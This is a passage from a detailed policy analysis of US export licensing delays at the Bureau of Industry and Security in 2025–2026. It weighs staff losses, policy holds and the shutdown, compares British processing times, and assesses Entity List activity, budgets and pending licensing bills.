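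0.85 × (322 ÷ 365) = 0.75

That matches the reported 25% fall, so the fall doesn't require a secret freeze or a collapse in staffing.

Part of the drop in applications also came from a rule that reduced licensing requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom. Applications for the two countries were down by about half in the first three months of 2025 from a year earlier, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). However, the rule had been in force since April 2024, so these applications were already lower for most of that year. If the two countries had made up a tenth of all applications, the rule would explain only 1.5 of the 15 percentage points.

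The calculation may also count the shutdown twice, because exporters had less reason to apply while reviews were stalled. If they filed nothing for 43 days and never made up for it, the shutdown alone would have cut applications by 12%, which is most of the 15% fall. Multiplying by 322/365 would then subtract the shutdown a second time. Without that step, the expected fall in output would be only 15%, leaving the other ten points unexplained. But exporters presumably filed many of the postponed applications later, so the double counting is probably only partial.

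If exporters did keep filing, their applications were still pending when the government reopened in mid-November. The calculation then works only if BIS had not caught up by the end of the year, which fits the earlier estimate that pending applications grew by about 4,100.

Staff losses could explain the total about as well. If output were proportional to headcount and a fifth of the licensing staff had left on January 1, the departures and the shutdown together would have cut output by 29%. If the same people had left evenly over the year, the cut would have been 21%. The reported 25% is halfway between, so output alone can't show whether BIS had too little work or too few staff.

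Fewer applications should have shortened waiting times, but a shutdown lengthens them, both for applications already under review and for new ones queued behind them. After the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, BIS staff could tell exporters only that they would process submissions in the order received, according to FreightWaves' *Patience tried by export license backlog*.

The 2025 shutdown could have added roughly ten days to that year's average, assuming that all reviews stopped and that BIS still decided every affected application by December 31. Without the shutdown, the official average might have been nearer 52 days, below the 2024 average. This counts in the administration's favor, though the average excludes applications still on hold.

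BIS has coped with a long shutdown before. Although the government was closed when 2019 began, the bureau processed license applications for exports to Japan in an average of 13 days that year, according to its trade statistics. Most of those licenses were for items such as military aircraft parts and electronics, so 13 days is not a fair target for a difficult chip license. But the average suggests that the bureau then had enough spare capacity to recover quickly.

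### Which applications waited longest

The spread of waiting times is more useful than the average for telling a staff shortage from policy holds. If BIS just had too few people, most applications should have slowed, and exporters of aircraft parts should be complaining about as much as exporters of chips. Policy holds should instead leave some applications waiting for a very long time while the rest move at close to normal speed.

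The wide gap between the official average for 2025 and the waits that technology exporters reported to CSIS looks more like the result of holds on some applications than of a general staff shortage. The survey was biased toward companies with bad experiences, but if only a few companies were waiting 300 days, the delays were even more uneven, which is still more consistent with holds.

The general queue alone also can't explain a 300-day wait. Adding the 4,100 increase to the estimated 6,700 applications pending for 2024 gives a backlog of about 10,800 at the end of 2025. BIS finished about 95 applications per open day in 2025, counting weekends, and at that pace it would have cleared them all in about 114 days.

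The delay could also come from a shortage of specialists, which can look very much like a policy hold. Losing a few chip engineers would slow applications for chipmaking tools but not for rifle scopes. Respondents to the CSIS survey complained that BIS lacked staff with enough semiconductor expertise, and they reported especially long delays for deemed exports.

Comparing destinations should help separate the effect of staff shortages from that of the holds, because a shortage of engineers delays a license for a chipmaking tool whether the tool is going to China or to Germany, while most of the reported holds concern China. The CSIS survey offers some evidence for both causes. Companies focused on China reported longer waits, but the few others also had long waits, and some of them may also sell to China.

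A rough calculation from Kendler's figures suggests that slow China cases do not explain the whole delay. If applications for China were still 11% of the total in 2025 and took 210 days, the median that the China-focused companies reported for all their licenses, the other applications would have averaged 44 days to bring the overall average to 62. That is about 40% longer than their 2023 average of 31 days.

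There were probably two slowdowns. A moderate one affected ordinary licenses and had mostly happened by the end of 2024. A much worse one affected licenses for chips and for China in 2025. Holds by senior officials were most likely the main cause of this one, with the loss of specialists adding to it. The evidence for the second slowdown is weaker than it should be because it comes largely from surveys of unhappy companies.

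Exporters tend to blame BIS more than the other departments. In its July survey, the US-China Business Council (2026) found that 30% of companies thought BIS followed its procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for other export control agencies. The survey reflects the opinions of about 30 companies, and both scores are low, but the gap is weak evidence against the idea that Defense and Energy are the main bottleneck.

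### How the causes could make each other worse

Staff losses and closer control from the top can each worsen the delays caused by the other, though they are often presented as rival explanations. A senior licensing officer already had to countersign every application before approval, according to *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general. When experienced officers leave, fewer people can countersign, and those who remain get more questions from less experienced colleagues.

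The under secretary then also has to approve the license. If he asks why an officer recommended it, someone has to reread the file and write an explanation, which takes time from other applications. If the person who knew the product has left, the explanation will take longer and may not satisfy him. An official with no trusted expert to consult may also prefer to leave a hard case undecided.

A simple queueing model shows why two modest problems can cause a large delay. In this model the average wait is inversely proportional to spare capacity. Imagine an office that receives 100 applications a day and can handle 120:

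| Change | Daily capacity | Spare capacity | Average wait compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 20 | 1 |
| Extra approvals take 5% of staff time | 114 | 14 | 1.4 times |
| A tenth of capacity is lost | 108 | 8 | 2.5 times |
| Both | 102.6 | 2.6 | 7.7 times |

The numbers are invented, but an office near its limit generally slows down sharply when it loses a little more capacity and speeds up sharply when its workload falls. If applications in this example fell by 15%, as they reportedly did at BIS, the wait with both problems would be only 1.1 times the original.

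So this interaction probably didn't slow the whole bureau much in 2025. The effect could still have been severe in semiconductor licensing, since that area lost its director and nobody has reported whether applications fell there.

### The data that would separate the causes

BIS could settle much of this by publishing median waits by country and type of item, and how many days applications spend at each stage. The median is the wait of the middle application, so a few extreme cases barely affect it. Comparing the median with the slowest tenth of cases would show whether everyone is waiting longer or only some exporters are.

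| Possible cause | Whose wait should grow | Where the extra days should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Too few licensing officers | Most exporters | Before an officer starts work, and during the first review |
| Loss of a few specialists | Exporters of the products they handled, whatever the destination | During the technical review |
| Policy holds | Exporters to certain countries or buyers | Wherever officials stop the file, often after the other departments have answered |
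| Required approval by the under secretary | Nearly everyone, by a similar number of days | After the countersignature |
| Closer review of risks | Exporters of sensitive goods, with more denials and conditions | During BIS's review and at the other departments |
| The shutdown | Anyone with an application open in late 2025 | At every stage |

The figures would need to include pending applications and their ages, or they would leave out the longest holds. They would also need to cover 2023 and 2024, since data starting in 2025 couldn't explain the earlier rise. The product categories would have to be fairly narrow because, as CSET points out, the bureau's aggregated data don't show how many of the items are highly sensitive.

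Publishing these figures should not require a new way of recording applications. The inspector general's audit found that the review process produces an audit trail, and exporters can already follow some of the stages online. BIS used to publish averages for individual countries, including Japan, and GAO once charted how many licenses Commerce finished in each 30-day interval during fiscal 2000, when its average was 50 days. The time between the countersignature and the final decision would be especially useful. If it is only a day or two for nearly every license, Kessler's review can't be causing a general delay. If it is several weeks, hiring more licensing officers won't shorten that wait.

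## What the delays cost and whether they improve security

Exporters say they have lost customers because of slow licensing. That is probably true of many firms, but most of the evidence comes from anonymous surveys and is about China rather than allies. Whether the delays have made the United States safer depends on what officials do with the extra time and whether buyers can get similar products elsewhere.

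### Delayed exports and lost sales

In CSIS's early 2026 survey, 76% of the firms that gave a value had more than $10 million in exports waiting for licenses, and 24% had more than $50 million. The largest answers were $100 million, $160 million, $600 million and $6.5 billion. CSIS calls the last one an extreme outlier it could not verify, and suggests the firm may have counted its exposure for a whole product line.

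The percentages fit 17 firms, with 13 above $10 million and four above $50 million, presumably the four just listed. Without the outlier, the other 16 firms' delayed exports would total between $950 million and $1.35 billion. So within this sample, CSIS's headline finding that the delays affect billions of dollars in exports depends on the one answer it couldn't check. The national total could still easily reach billions, since about a third of respondents gave no figure and most exporters never saw the survey. Nvidia's H20 orders alone were worth billions in the summer of 2025.

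The value of a delayed export is a poor measure of the loss, because the export can still go ahead. If a $10 million shipment leaves six months late and the exporter pays 8% annual interest, the delay adds about $400,000 in financing costs. If the customer cancels, the exporter loses the whole profit on the order and perhaps later orders too.

Of the firms CSIS surveyed, 54% (probably 14 of 26) said they had lost business or contracts because of the delays, and 62% (probably 16) said the delays had damaged relationships with customers. CSIS gives no value for the lost business. One firm in five was restructuring its operations to avoid products under certain classification numbers, a change that could outlast the delays.

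The US-China Business Council asked companies about losses more directly. Zheng reports that 36% had lost at least tens of millions of dollars because of delayed licenses, and that several had lost hundreds of millions or billions. Of the companies, 73% had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 55% to other foreign ones. Not all of the survey's 31 respondents seem to have answered these questions. The percentages fit 11 or 22 answers, so the 36% is probably four or eight companies. Zheng doesn't explain how the companies estimated their losses, and they could easily have counted orders they might not have won even without the delays.

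Some costs don't involve shipments. About a third of the companies complained of delays in deemed export licenses, and some described trouble recruiting foreign nationals or staffing research projects.

### Sales to allies

Neither survey gives a figure for business lost in allied countries. CSIS couldn't separate allied destinations from China, and the Council's survey was mainly about China. The best-known case involving a named company, Nvidia's H20, also concerned China. No company seems to have publicly identified a shipment to an ally that BIS delayed, or said what the delay cost. Companies may not want to criticize the agency that decides their applications, so their silence doesn't mean there were no losses. But there is currently little evidence that slow licensing hurts sales to Canada or Japan beyond the chip association's 76-day average and general complaints.

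Allied buyers might be able to switch suppliers more easily than Chinese buyers. In the CSIS survey, 88% of firms said that foreign competitors made comparable products. They most often named competitors in China (65%), the European Union (52%), Japan (39%) and South Korea (35%). A Canadian factory can usually buy from most of these places, but a Chinese factory has fewer options if the supplier's government restricts the sale. In the survey, 39% of firms said their foreign competitors faced comparable controls, while 43% said they didn't.

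### Licensing times in Britain

In the CSIS survey, firms familiar with foreign systems said most allied governments decide within 60 days, while the United States takes 6 to 12 months or longer. Britain's published statistics are broadly consistent with the figure for allies. Britain aims to finish 70% of standard applications within 20 working days (four weeks) and 99% within 60 working days (twelve weeks). The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that it missed both targets in 2025 and has met the 99% target only twice since 2013. Still, half of the applications in its main system took 19 working days (about 27 calendar days) or less.

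Britain is moving from an older computer system to a newer one and publishes separate figures for each. The 2022 figures below come from the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025), and the early 2026 figures come from its *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026).

| Period | Median in working days, older system | Finished within 60 working days, older system | Median in working days, newer system | Finished within 60 working days, newer system |
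|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | 89% | not given | not given |
| 2023 | 20 | 87% | 25 | 92% |
| 2024 | 16 | 84% | 22 | 93% |
| 2025 | 20 | 72% | 19 | 91% |
| January to March 2026 | 18 | 78% | 16 | 92% |

Comparing Britain's median of 27 days with the US average of 62 exaggerates the difference, because very slow cases push up only the average. The UK government's *Strategic export controls* methodology explains that Britain also excludes time spent waiting for documents or answers from the applicant. In Britain's newer system, the count restarts whenever an exporter amends the application. Both countries' figures include applications that turned out not to need a license.

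Across both its systems in 2025, Britain finished 53% of applications within 28 calendar days and another 35% within 84 days, while 12% took longer. If these groups averaged 18, 50 and 130 days, the overall British average would be roughly 43 days. That is about 30% less than the US figure, a much smaller gap than the one exporters describe. The mix of goods also differs, because Britain's figures include weapons, which the State Department licenses in the United States.

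Closer scrutiny doesn't have to slow down the whole licensing system. Britain, like the US, has had to deal with sanctions on Russia, tighter controls on China and closer checks on emerging technology, all while changing computer systems. Yet it finished about the same share of applications within 60 working days in 2025 (88%) as in 2022 (89%), while the US average rose from 37 days to 62. Britain's caseload included hard cases too, as China was the second most common destination for its standard permanent licenses in 2025.

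Britain may have had more staff for its workload than the United States. The export control unit in its trade department had 120 people at the end of 2024 and processed about 15,500 standard applications that year, or 129 per person. The figure for Export Administration in 2023 was about 186. Both units do other work, so this comparison is very rough.

### What a wait can achieve

BIS has good reason to make some exporters wait, because it can approve a harmless sale later but can't recall a chip that has reached the wrong buyer. Officials also need time to check whether the company named on the application is the real customer. In his July 2026 testimony, Kessler described an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers containing advanced chips through Southeast Asia. In Britain, 437 of the 508 standard applications that the government refused in 2025 raised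 a risk of diversion to an undesirable user or use.

A delay helps in this way only if someone uses the time to investigate the application. Spending two weeks checking who owns a data center in Malaysia may expose a front company, but nobody learns anything about the owner while the application sits in a queue for six months.

A long wait for a license can still improve security by temporarily keeping a product from a dangerous buyer. This works best when the buyer has no other source. Buyers of advanced AI chips have few other sources, because US rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. If a Chinese AI developer gets its chips six months late, it has less computing power in the meantime.

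Many of the delayed products seem to have comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 82% of companies said this was true of items covered by their pending licenses, and 64% said both Chinese and other foreign firms sold them. Imran Khalid (2026) cites the survey in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* to argue that the delays mainly hurt American business. If a Chinese factory can buy an equivalent sensor from a German company next week, delaying the American one doesn't stop the factory from getting a sensor. The US government also loses the chance to set conditions on the sale and check how the buyer uses the sensor.

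However, the 82% counts companies, probably only nine or 18. It doesn't support the claim in Zheng's summary that most pending licenses are for items already available in China, since a company with one replaceable product and ten unique ones might have answered yes. The exporters also decided what was "comparable", and they have an interest in defining it loosely. If the substitute is less accurate or breaks down more often, a delay still hurts the buyer. Foreign availability is a good reason to question long waits for particular products, but BIS would have to check each claim.

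### Slow on routine licenses, lax on risks

In a July 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren complains that BIS holds routine applications indefinitely while neglecting real threats. Her examples of neglect include giving the Emirati company G42 access to AI chips without a license, suspending the Affiliates Rule and failing to update the Entity List. *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) reports a similar criticism that Commerce cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

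Warren is the committee's senior Democrat and relies heavily on press reports, but the public record supports her on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published on October 9, added 29 entries: 19 in China, nine in Turkey and one in the United Arab Emirates. BIS then seems to have made no additions for more than 13 months. From 2018 to 2024 it made additions every 35 days on average, according to Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). One of Warren's questions refers to four additions in 2026, but her letter also says there had been none, so she probably meant the four Federal Register notices it mentions.

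The list becomes less useful if BIS stops updating it, because companies change their names and buy through new intermediaries. Koren and Spicher cite Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 as the company renamed itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security made much the same argument when it issued the Affiliates Rule, warning that listed companies could create new foreign firms to get around the list. The rule would have covered an estimated 20,000 additional companies in China alone, without BIS having to find and name each one. For about a year, BIS neither enforced the rule nor added new names to the list. Many exporters welcomed the suspension. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 85% of companies said that bringing the rule back would have a moderate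 or severe effect on their business.

BIS also had candidates for the list. Warren's letter cites a June 2026 Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the government had held off blacklisting the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 firms deemed security risks. It's unclear who made that decision. Warren writes that BIS reportedly refused to add the companies, but she also quotes Politico as reporting that the administration blocked BIS from adding them.

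Koren and Spicher connect the halt to the truce with China. After Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, Commerce paused export control actions affecting China. If the truce explains the halt, then the halt was a diplomatic concession that more staff wouldn't have prevented. It might have been worth making if China gave enough in return. But a truce with China doesn't obviously explain why BIS also stopped adding companies in places like Turkey.

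### The enforcement record

Kessler says enforcement does more for security than new restrictions. Besides the $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, he cited a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems for illegally exporting chip design software and a $36 million settlement with Bosch over electronics and automotive software that ended up with an Entity List company. By mid-July 2026, BIS had imposed twice as much in administrative penalties as in all of 2025.

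These cases depend heavily on the Entity List, though. Koren and Spicher found that six of the seven export enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 stemmed from Entity List violations. If officials think a company is dangerous but don't list it, exporters can often keep selling to it legally, and investigators have no violation to pursue. BIS can collect large penalties for a while from cases involving companies it listed years ago, but it will find fewer cases if it doesn't keep the list current.

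Kessler also told Congress that his investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle. That is a good argument for giving them more money and for using the Entity List, since BIS can list a company because of a risk without proving a crime.

### The additions of November 2026

BIS has since resumed adding companies to the Entity List. On November 23, 2026, it filed a rule listing Megaspeed International and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. US officials are investigating Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, over possible smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Applications to sell to the seven firms now face a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and investigations in Singapore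 and the United States are continuing, Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

BIS took a long time to act against Megaspeed. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS listed it. By then Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed had become a public scandal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had blamed Lutnick for the inaction, and Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Trump defended Lutnick, saying he was simply being careful not to upset China.

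Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing would stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. The rule lacks a footnote that BIS often uses to make clear that a listing covers foreign-made products containing American technology. BIS rejected this reading and said that existing rules cover such chips.

Seven additions are also far fewer than the 465 that BIS made in 2023. None of the seven is in China, although one, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. BIS hasn't said whether any of the seven were among the more than 100 companies that officials had flagged, or what it plans to do about the rest.

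## What would shorten the wait

BIS could shorten the wait by hiring more reviewers, leaving routine cases to career staff or requiring fewer licenses. Congress could also press BIS with deadlines. So far, most of the new money has gone to enforcement, which does little for a company waiting for a license. Neither of the two main licensing bills before Congress would force BIS to decide an application.

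### Money and hiring

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). That was a 23% increase, most of it for hundreds of new enforcement jobs, according to the April article in Transport Topics. Under Secretary Kessler had told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that he would use most of the increase to hire hundreds of people for compliance and enforcement (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025).

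The original request favored enforcement even more heavily. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $106 million and 226 positions for enforcement, against $6 million and 19 positions for specialized engineers. Enforcement seems to have received far fewer than 226 positions. Kessler put its fiscal 2026 size at 299 positions, only 52 more than GAO counted for fiscal 2024. Either the "hundreds" of new jobs was an exaggeration or the counts use different definitions.

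BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026, which would nearly replace the 101 employees it had lost. But most of the money was for enforcement, so most of the hires presumably would be too. It's unclear whether BIS met the goal. Kessler's prepared testimony that month gave numbers of positions but not how many were filled. In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren asked how many of the vacated positions BIS was permanently eliminating, and no reply seems to be public.

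For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $450 million, nearly double the 2026 budget. Kessler told Congress that this would increase enforcement from 299 positions to 669 and its funding from $122 million to $301 million. Export Administration would get 38 more positions and $11.7 million, plus $20 million for tariff investigations. The request would probably bring the bureau to 1,077 positions in total. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* describes all 1,077 as additions, but the new jobs it lists add up to 425. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, and it is unclear how much Congress has provided for it.

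The 38 positions would support enforcement rather than add licensing officers. Kessler described them as engineers and technical experts who would make "licensing determinations" for enforcement cases, which means working out whether a past shipment needed a license. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* notes that they would also serve as expert witnesses, and complains that the bureau's budget statement offers nothing to build up licensing or guidance for exporters.

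These hires could still help applicants indirectly, by freeing engineers who now split their time between investigations and licensing. But the request may include too few new engineers. At the 2025 ratio of 33 technical staff to about 150 investigators, the 290 new agents in the request would need about 64 engineers, 26 more than it includes. If BIS took the difference from its existing staff, fewer engineers could be left to review licenses, even with a budget that nearly doubled the bureau.

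Replacing the people who left Export Administration would cost little compared with the increase requested for enforcement. The 38 positions cost about $308,000 each, so 40 at the same price would cost about $12.3 million, or 7% of that increase. Licensing officers may well cost less than specialized engineers.

More reviewers would mainly help with ordinary applications. Figures from Bloomberg's sources imply that in 2025 BIS received about 95 applications a day and finished about 95 on each day the government was open. That left no spare capacity to clear the 4,100 or so applications that had apparently piled up by the end of the year. If output is proportional to headcount, refilling a unit that has lost a fifth of its people would add about 24 decisions a day. Once the new officers had learned the work, BIS could clear those 4,100 in about six months, except for any that were waiting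 for senior officials to settle a policy.

### The BIS Licensing Efficiency Act

Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the BIS Licensing Efficiency Act (H.R. 8289) on April 15, 2026, but they disagree about how bad the delays are. In *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Gregory Meeks, 2026), Meeks says a "massive backlog" has significantly harmed American industry, while Issa applauds BIS for its efforts to streamline regulation and says the bill would give companies more certainty.

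The bill opens with findings about existing law and a nonbinding statement that American companies can lose business because of long delays. Under its main clause, in the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce "should" decide within 90 days and notify the applicant. This is weaker than the sponsors' announcement, which describes the bill as directing BIS to decide within that time.

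| | Existing rules | H.R. 8289 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the count | When BIS registers the application | When the exporter submits it |
| By day 90 | The government must resolve the application or refer it to the President | The Secretary "should" decide and notify the exporter |
| Pauses | Allowed for listed reasons | None listed |
| After 120 days | No further step | The Secretary must tell the exporter the application's status and the reason for the delay |

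The new count would better measure how long exporters wait, since it starts earlier and doesn't stop. But a missed deadline would have no more consequences than it does now. The bill also keeps the 2018 aim of 30 days, so the law would contain two nonbinding targets.

When another department misses its deadline, the regulations treat it as having no objection. Congress could have gone further in H.R. 8289, which has no equivalent rule for when BIS is late. Automatic approval on day 91 would be reckless for AI chips, and BIS might respond by denying more applications. A safer rule would send late cases to the Operating Committee or another named body, where someone would have to defend the delay. That could help with policy holds, which hiring more licensing officers can't fix.

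The notice at 120 days is mandatory, so an exporter whose application was on hold would learn this from BIS instead of hiring a well-connected lawyer to find out. The notice's usefulness would depend on how specific BIS was, because "under policy review" would technically count as a reason. BIS would also have to ask for any information it still needed. Under the existing rules, the 90-day clock can stop while the applicant answers, so a late question could make an overdue application look less overdue.

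Under another clause, licensing officers with relevant expertise "shall play an essential role" in reviewing every application. This seems aimed at complaints that Kessler and other political appointees have pushed career staff aside. But officers already review applications before their superiors do, and BIS could argue that this satisfies the clause. The clause also doesn't limit the under secretary's power to block a license, or help when the officer with the expertise has left.

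### What the quarterly reports would show

The most useful part of the bill is probably its reporting requirement. BIS would have to send quarterly reports to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, starting within 90 days of enactment. The reports would include the number of applications submitted, their outcomes, and the average and median wait, broken down by country, classification number and type of export. BIS would also have to report how many applications had been pending for at least 90 days and summarize the reasons.

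The reports would fix several problems with the published average. BIS would have to count the wait from submission until it told the exporter its decision, and the number of long-pending applications would show whether some were being held even when the average wait looked reasonable. The breakdown by country and product would help distinguish delays caused by a shortage of chip specialists from those caused by a hold on exports to China.

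BIS would also have to report how many applications were at each stage on a given day. The bill doesn't ask for the time spent at each stage, but Congress could estimate it. If 2,000 applications had a countersignature and were waiting for final validation, and BIS validated 100 a day, the average wait at that stage would be about 20 days.

The first report under the bill would cover only the preceding year, so it couldn't explain why the average rose in 2024. The bill lists referrals to other departments, pre-license checks and "administrative backlog" as examples of reasons for delay, but not unsettled policy, so BIS might classify its policy holds as administrative backlog. The bill also doesn't require BIS to publish the reports, so exporters would depend on the committees to release them.

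CSIS recommended a similar arrangement, in which an oversight body would monitor deadlines through a quarterly report or a live dashboard without seeing the contents of applications. CSIS also wanted BIS to publish processing times regularly and to send exporters automatic updates and clearer explanations of policy holds. Better updates might save staff some of the time they spend answering calls and emails.

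Finally, H.R. 8289 would have GAO audit the licensing process, including whether BIS made decisions quickly enough in the preceding calendar year and where the bottlenecks were. GAO would have to start within 90 days of enactment and publish its report within a year. An audit might settle some of the dispute over causes, because GAO could examine internal records and question staff. But BIS wouldn't have to act on the findings, and the Commerce Department has already told GAO that it plans no further response to the recommendation for a long-term workforce plan.

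The House referred H.R. 8289 to the Foreign Affairs Committee the day it was introduced. It is unclear whether the committee has acted on the bill since.

### The BIS License Administration Enhancement Act

A second bill has advanced further but would do less about waiting times. By June 23, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the BIS License Administration Enhancement Act, and Senators Kevin Cramer (Republican) and Andy Kim (Democrat) had introduced it in the Senate (O'Kane, 2026, *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee*). The reasons for the bill included growing delays and worries about American technology reaching China.

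The bill would create technical advisory committees on subjects including chips, AI and quantum computing. Members must sign nondisclosure agreements, and BIS would replace them every three years (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). This would partly restore the contact with industry that William Reinsch and Representative Kamlager-Dove say the bureau has cut off. Outside engineers can explain new products to licensing officers, but they couldn't replace the bureau's own specialists because their employers may have applications pending.

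Commerce would also have 90 days to publish the standards that licensing officers should consider when an application faces a presumption of denial. Exporters now have to guess what might overcome that presumption. Clear standards could save reviewers work by leading some companies to drop hopeless applications and others to send the right evidence the first time. They would also make it harder for senior officials to leave a case undecided on the grounds that the policy was unclear.

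Another provision concerns "is-informed" letters, in which BIS tells a particular company that an export needs a license even though the published rules may not require one. BIS would have to enforce these publicly or end them within 60 days. O'Kane mentions that the AI developer Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in response to such a letter. The change would make the rules easier for other companies to follow, but it would speed up licensing only if BIS dropped some of the requirements.

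The bill would also require a report within 120 days on how well a 2025 BIS rule against AI chip smuggling is working, which would add to the bureau's work. Bennet says the bill would increase BIS's funding but gives no amount.

As of June the bill's next step was a vote of the full House, and it is unclear whether one has taken place. Congress could add either bill to the annual defense bill, as it did with the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Meeks has also drafted provisions similar to those of H.R. 8289 as an amendment to other House legislation. It is unclear whether the current defense bill includes any of these measures.

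### Leaving routine cases to career staff

CSIS proposes giving career staff more authority to decide routine or low-risk cases, so that senior officials can concentrate on sensitive ones. This would be the quickest remedy to adopt, because Kessler wouldn't need a new law or a larger budget.

Delegation would change little if he can only block licenses and rarely does, but it could help a great deal if every license has to wait for him. In that case, if 80 of every 100 applications were routine, for example, delegating them could cut his reviewing time by up to four-fifths.

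CSIS doesn't define a routine case, and the administration would probably object that career staff approved too many sensitive exports when they had more freedom. A narrow definition could answer much of that objection. BIS could let career staff approve repeat sales to previously licensed buyers in allied countries, provided that no department objects and the screening software finds nothing. H200s for China and anything for a company on the Entity List would still go to senior officials, who could also check a random sample of the staff's approvals. The checks wouldn't recover chips already sent to the wrong buyer, but they would show whether staff were being careless.

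Delegation won't work well if there are too few experienced people to delegate to, so it would need to be combined with some hiring. A senior officer still has to countersign each license, and many of those officers have left. CSIS also recommends more licensing officers, especially ones who know semiconductors.

CSIS concludes that the problems are mainly administrative and that BIS can solve them with its existing authority. That seems right for slow routine licenses. It is less convincing for exports to China, where officials may be holding applications because of trade talks. Those exporters need a decision, even if it's a refusal.

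### Fewer license requirements and the G42 change

Removing a license requirement ends the wait for the exports it covered and gives reviewers more time for the rest. In June 2025, an official said BIS was preparing to finalize rules reducing requirements for some space-related items and simplifying License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, according to Export Compliance Daily. That exception lets exporters send certain controlled goods to trusted countries without applying for a license each time.

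The space items offer only a small saving in work, since they made up less than 2% of applications in fiscal 2023. Military items that the State Department used to control made up nearly a third, and BIS approved most of those applications. A simpler exception covering more of this trade with close allies could therefore save far more work.

In July 2026, BIS gave the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 license-free access to AI chips, which is a poor example of this remedy. It carries a larger risk and saves little work, since BIS estimated only about 50 applications a year for the whole rule in the Federal Register.

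Even that may overstate the saving. Other companies in the UAE that want the same treatment must request an advisory opinion, and BIS examines their compliance record and the risks to national security. The same specialists may have to do this work, but the average processing time for licenses wouldn't include it. Advisory opinions on advanced computing were already slow in 2025.

The number of applications is also a poor measure of the risk, since a single license can cover thousands of chips. Before the change, BIS could examine each planned sale to G42 and set conditions on it. Now it relies more on its export control officer in the country, the Emirati authorities and the companies. In her letter, posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Warren objects that BIS made the change despite reported concerns about diversion to China and after Emirati officials and entities had invested hundreds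 of millions of dollars in Trump family cryptocurrency ventures.

Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* explains that the access covers only advanced computing items for these two companies and expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The companies still need a license where the end use or end user triggers one. This has mattered more since November, when BIS created an end-use requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies. On their face, the two rules let G42 buy the chips freely but not rent large amounts of their computing power to a Chinese company without permission.

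### More license requirements in November 2026

The November rule will add to the bureau's workload, but the security case for it is stronger. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import an AI chip could therefore use one in a Malaysian data center over the internet.

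An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its AI chips will go to a data center that provides more than a threshold amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million across all the chips. Each H200 has a performance below 21,000, so crossing it would take more than 570 of them. Morrison Foerster points out that an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several linked data centers, and that the requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

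The same rule also requires licenses for five more countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, which will add applications. Many large American cloud operators should not have to apply because the rule exempts companies with a US parent, but local companies and those from other foreign countries will.

The number of applications this will bring is hard to predict, but even a modest number could slow chip licensing, because each data center case raises difficult questions about who the customers are, who owns them and how much computing power they can use. BIS reviews these applications case by case and has little experience with them. Operators will probably also ask for advice on what counts as a linked data center. This work goes to the part of the bureau that exporters already describe as short of semiconductor expertise.

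According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury both ordered the rule and wrote it. So other parts of the government can make up for a shortage of rule writers at BIS, or overrule its leaders, but BIS still has to process license applications.

A license requirement lets BIS examine a data center's customers before the chips arrive. It won't stop an operator that hides its Chinese customers and never applies for a license, so BIS also needs investigators to enforce the rule. The larger enforcement budget should help with that.

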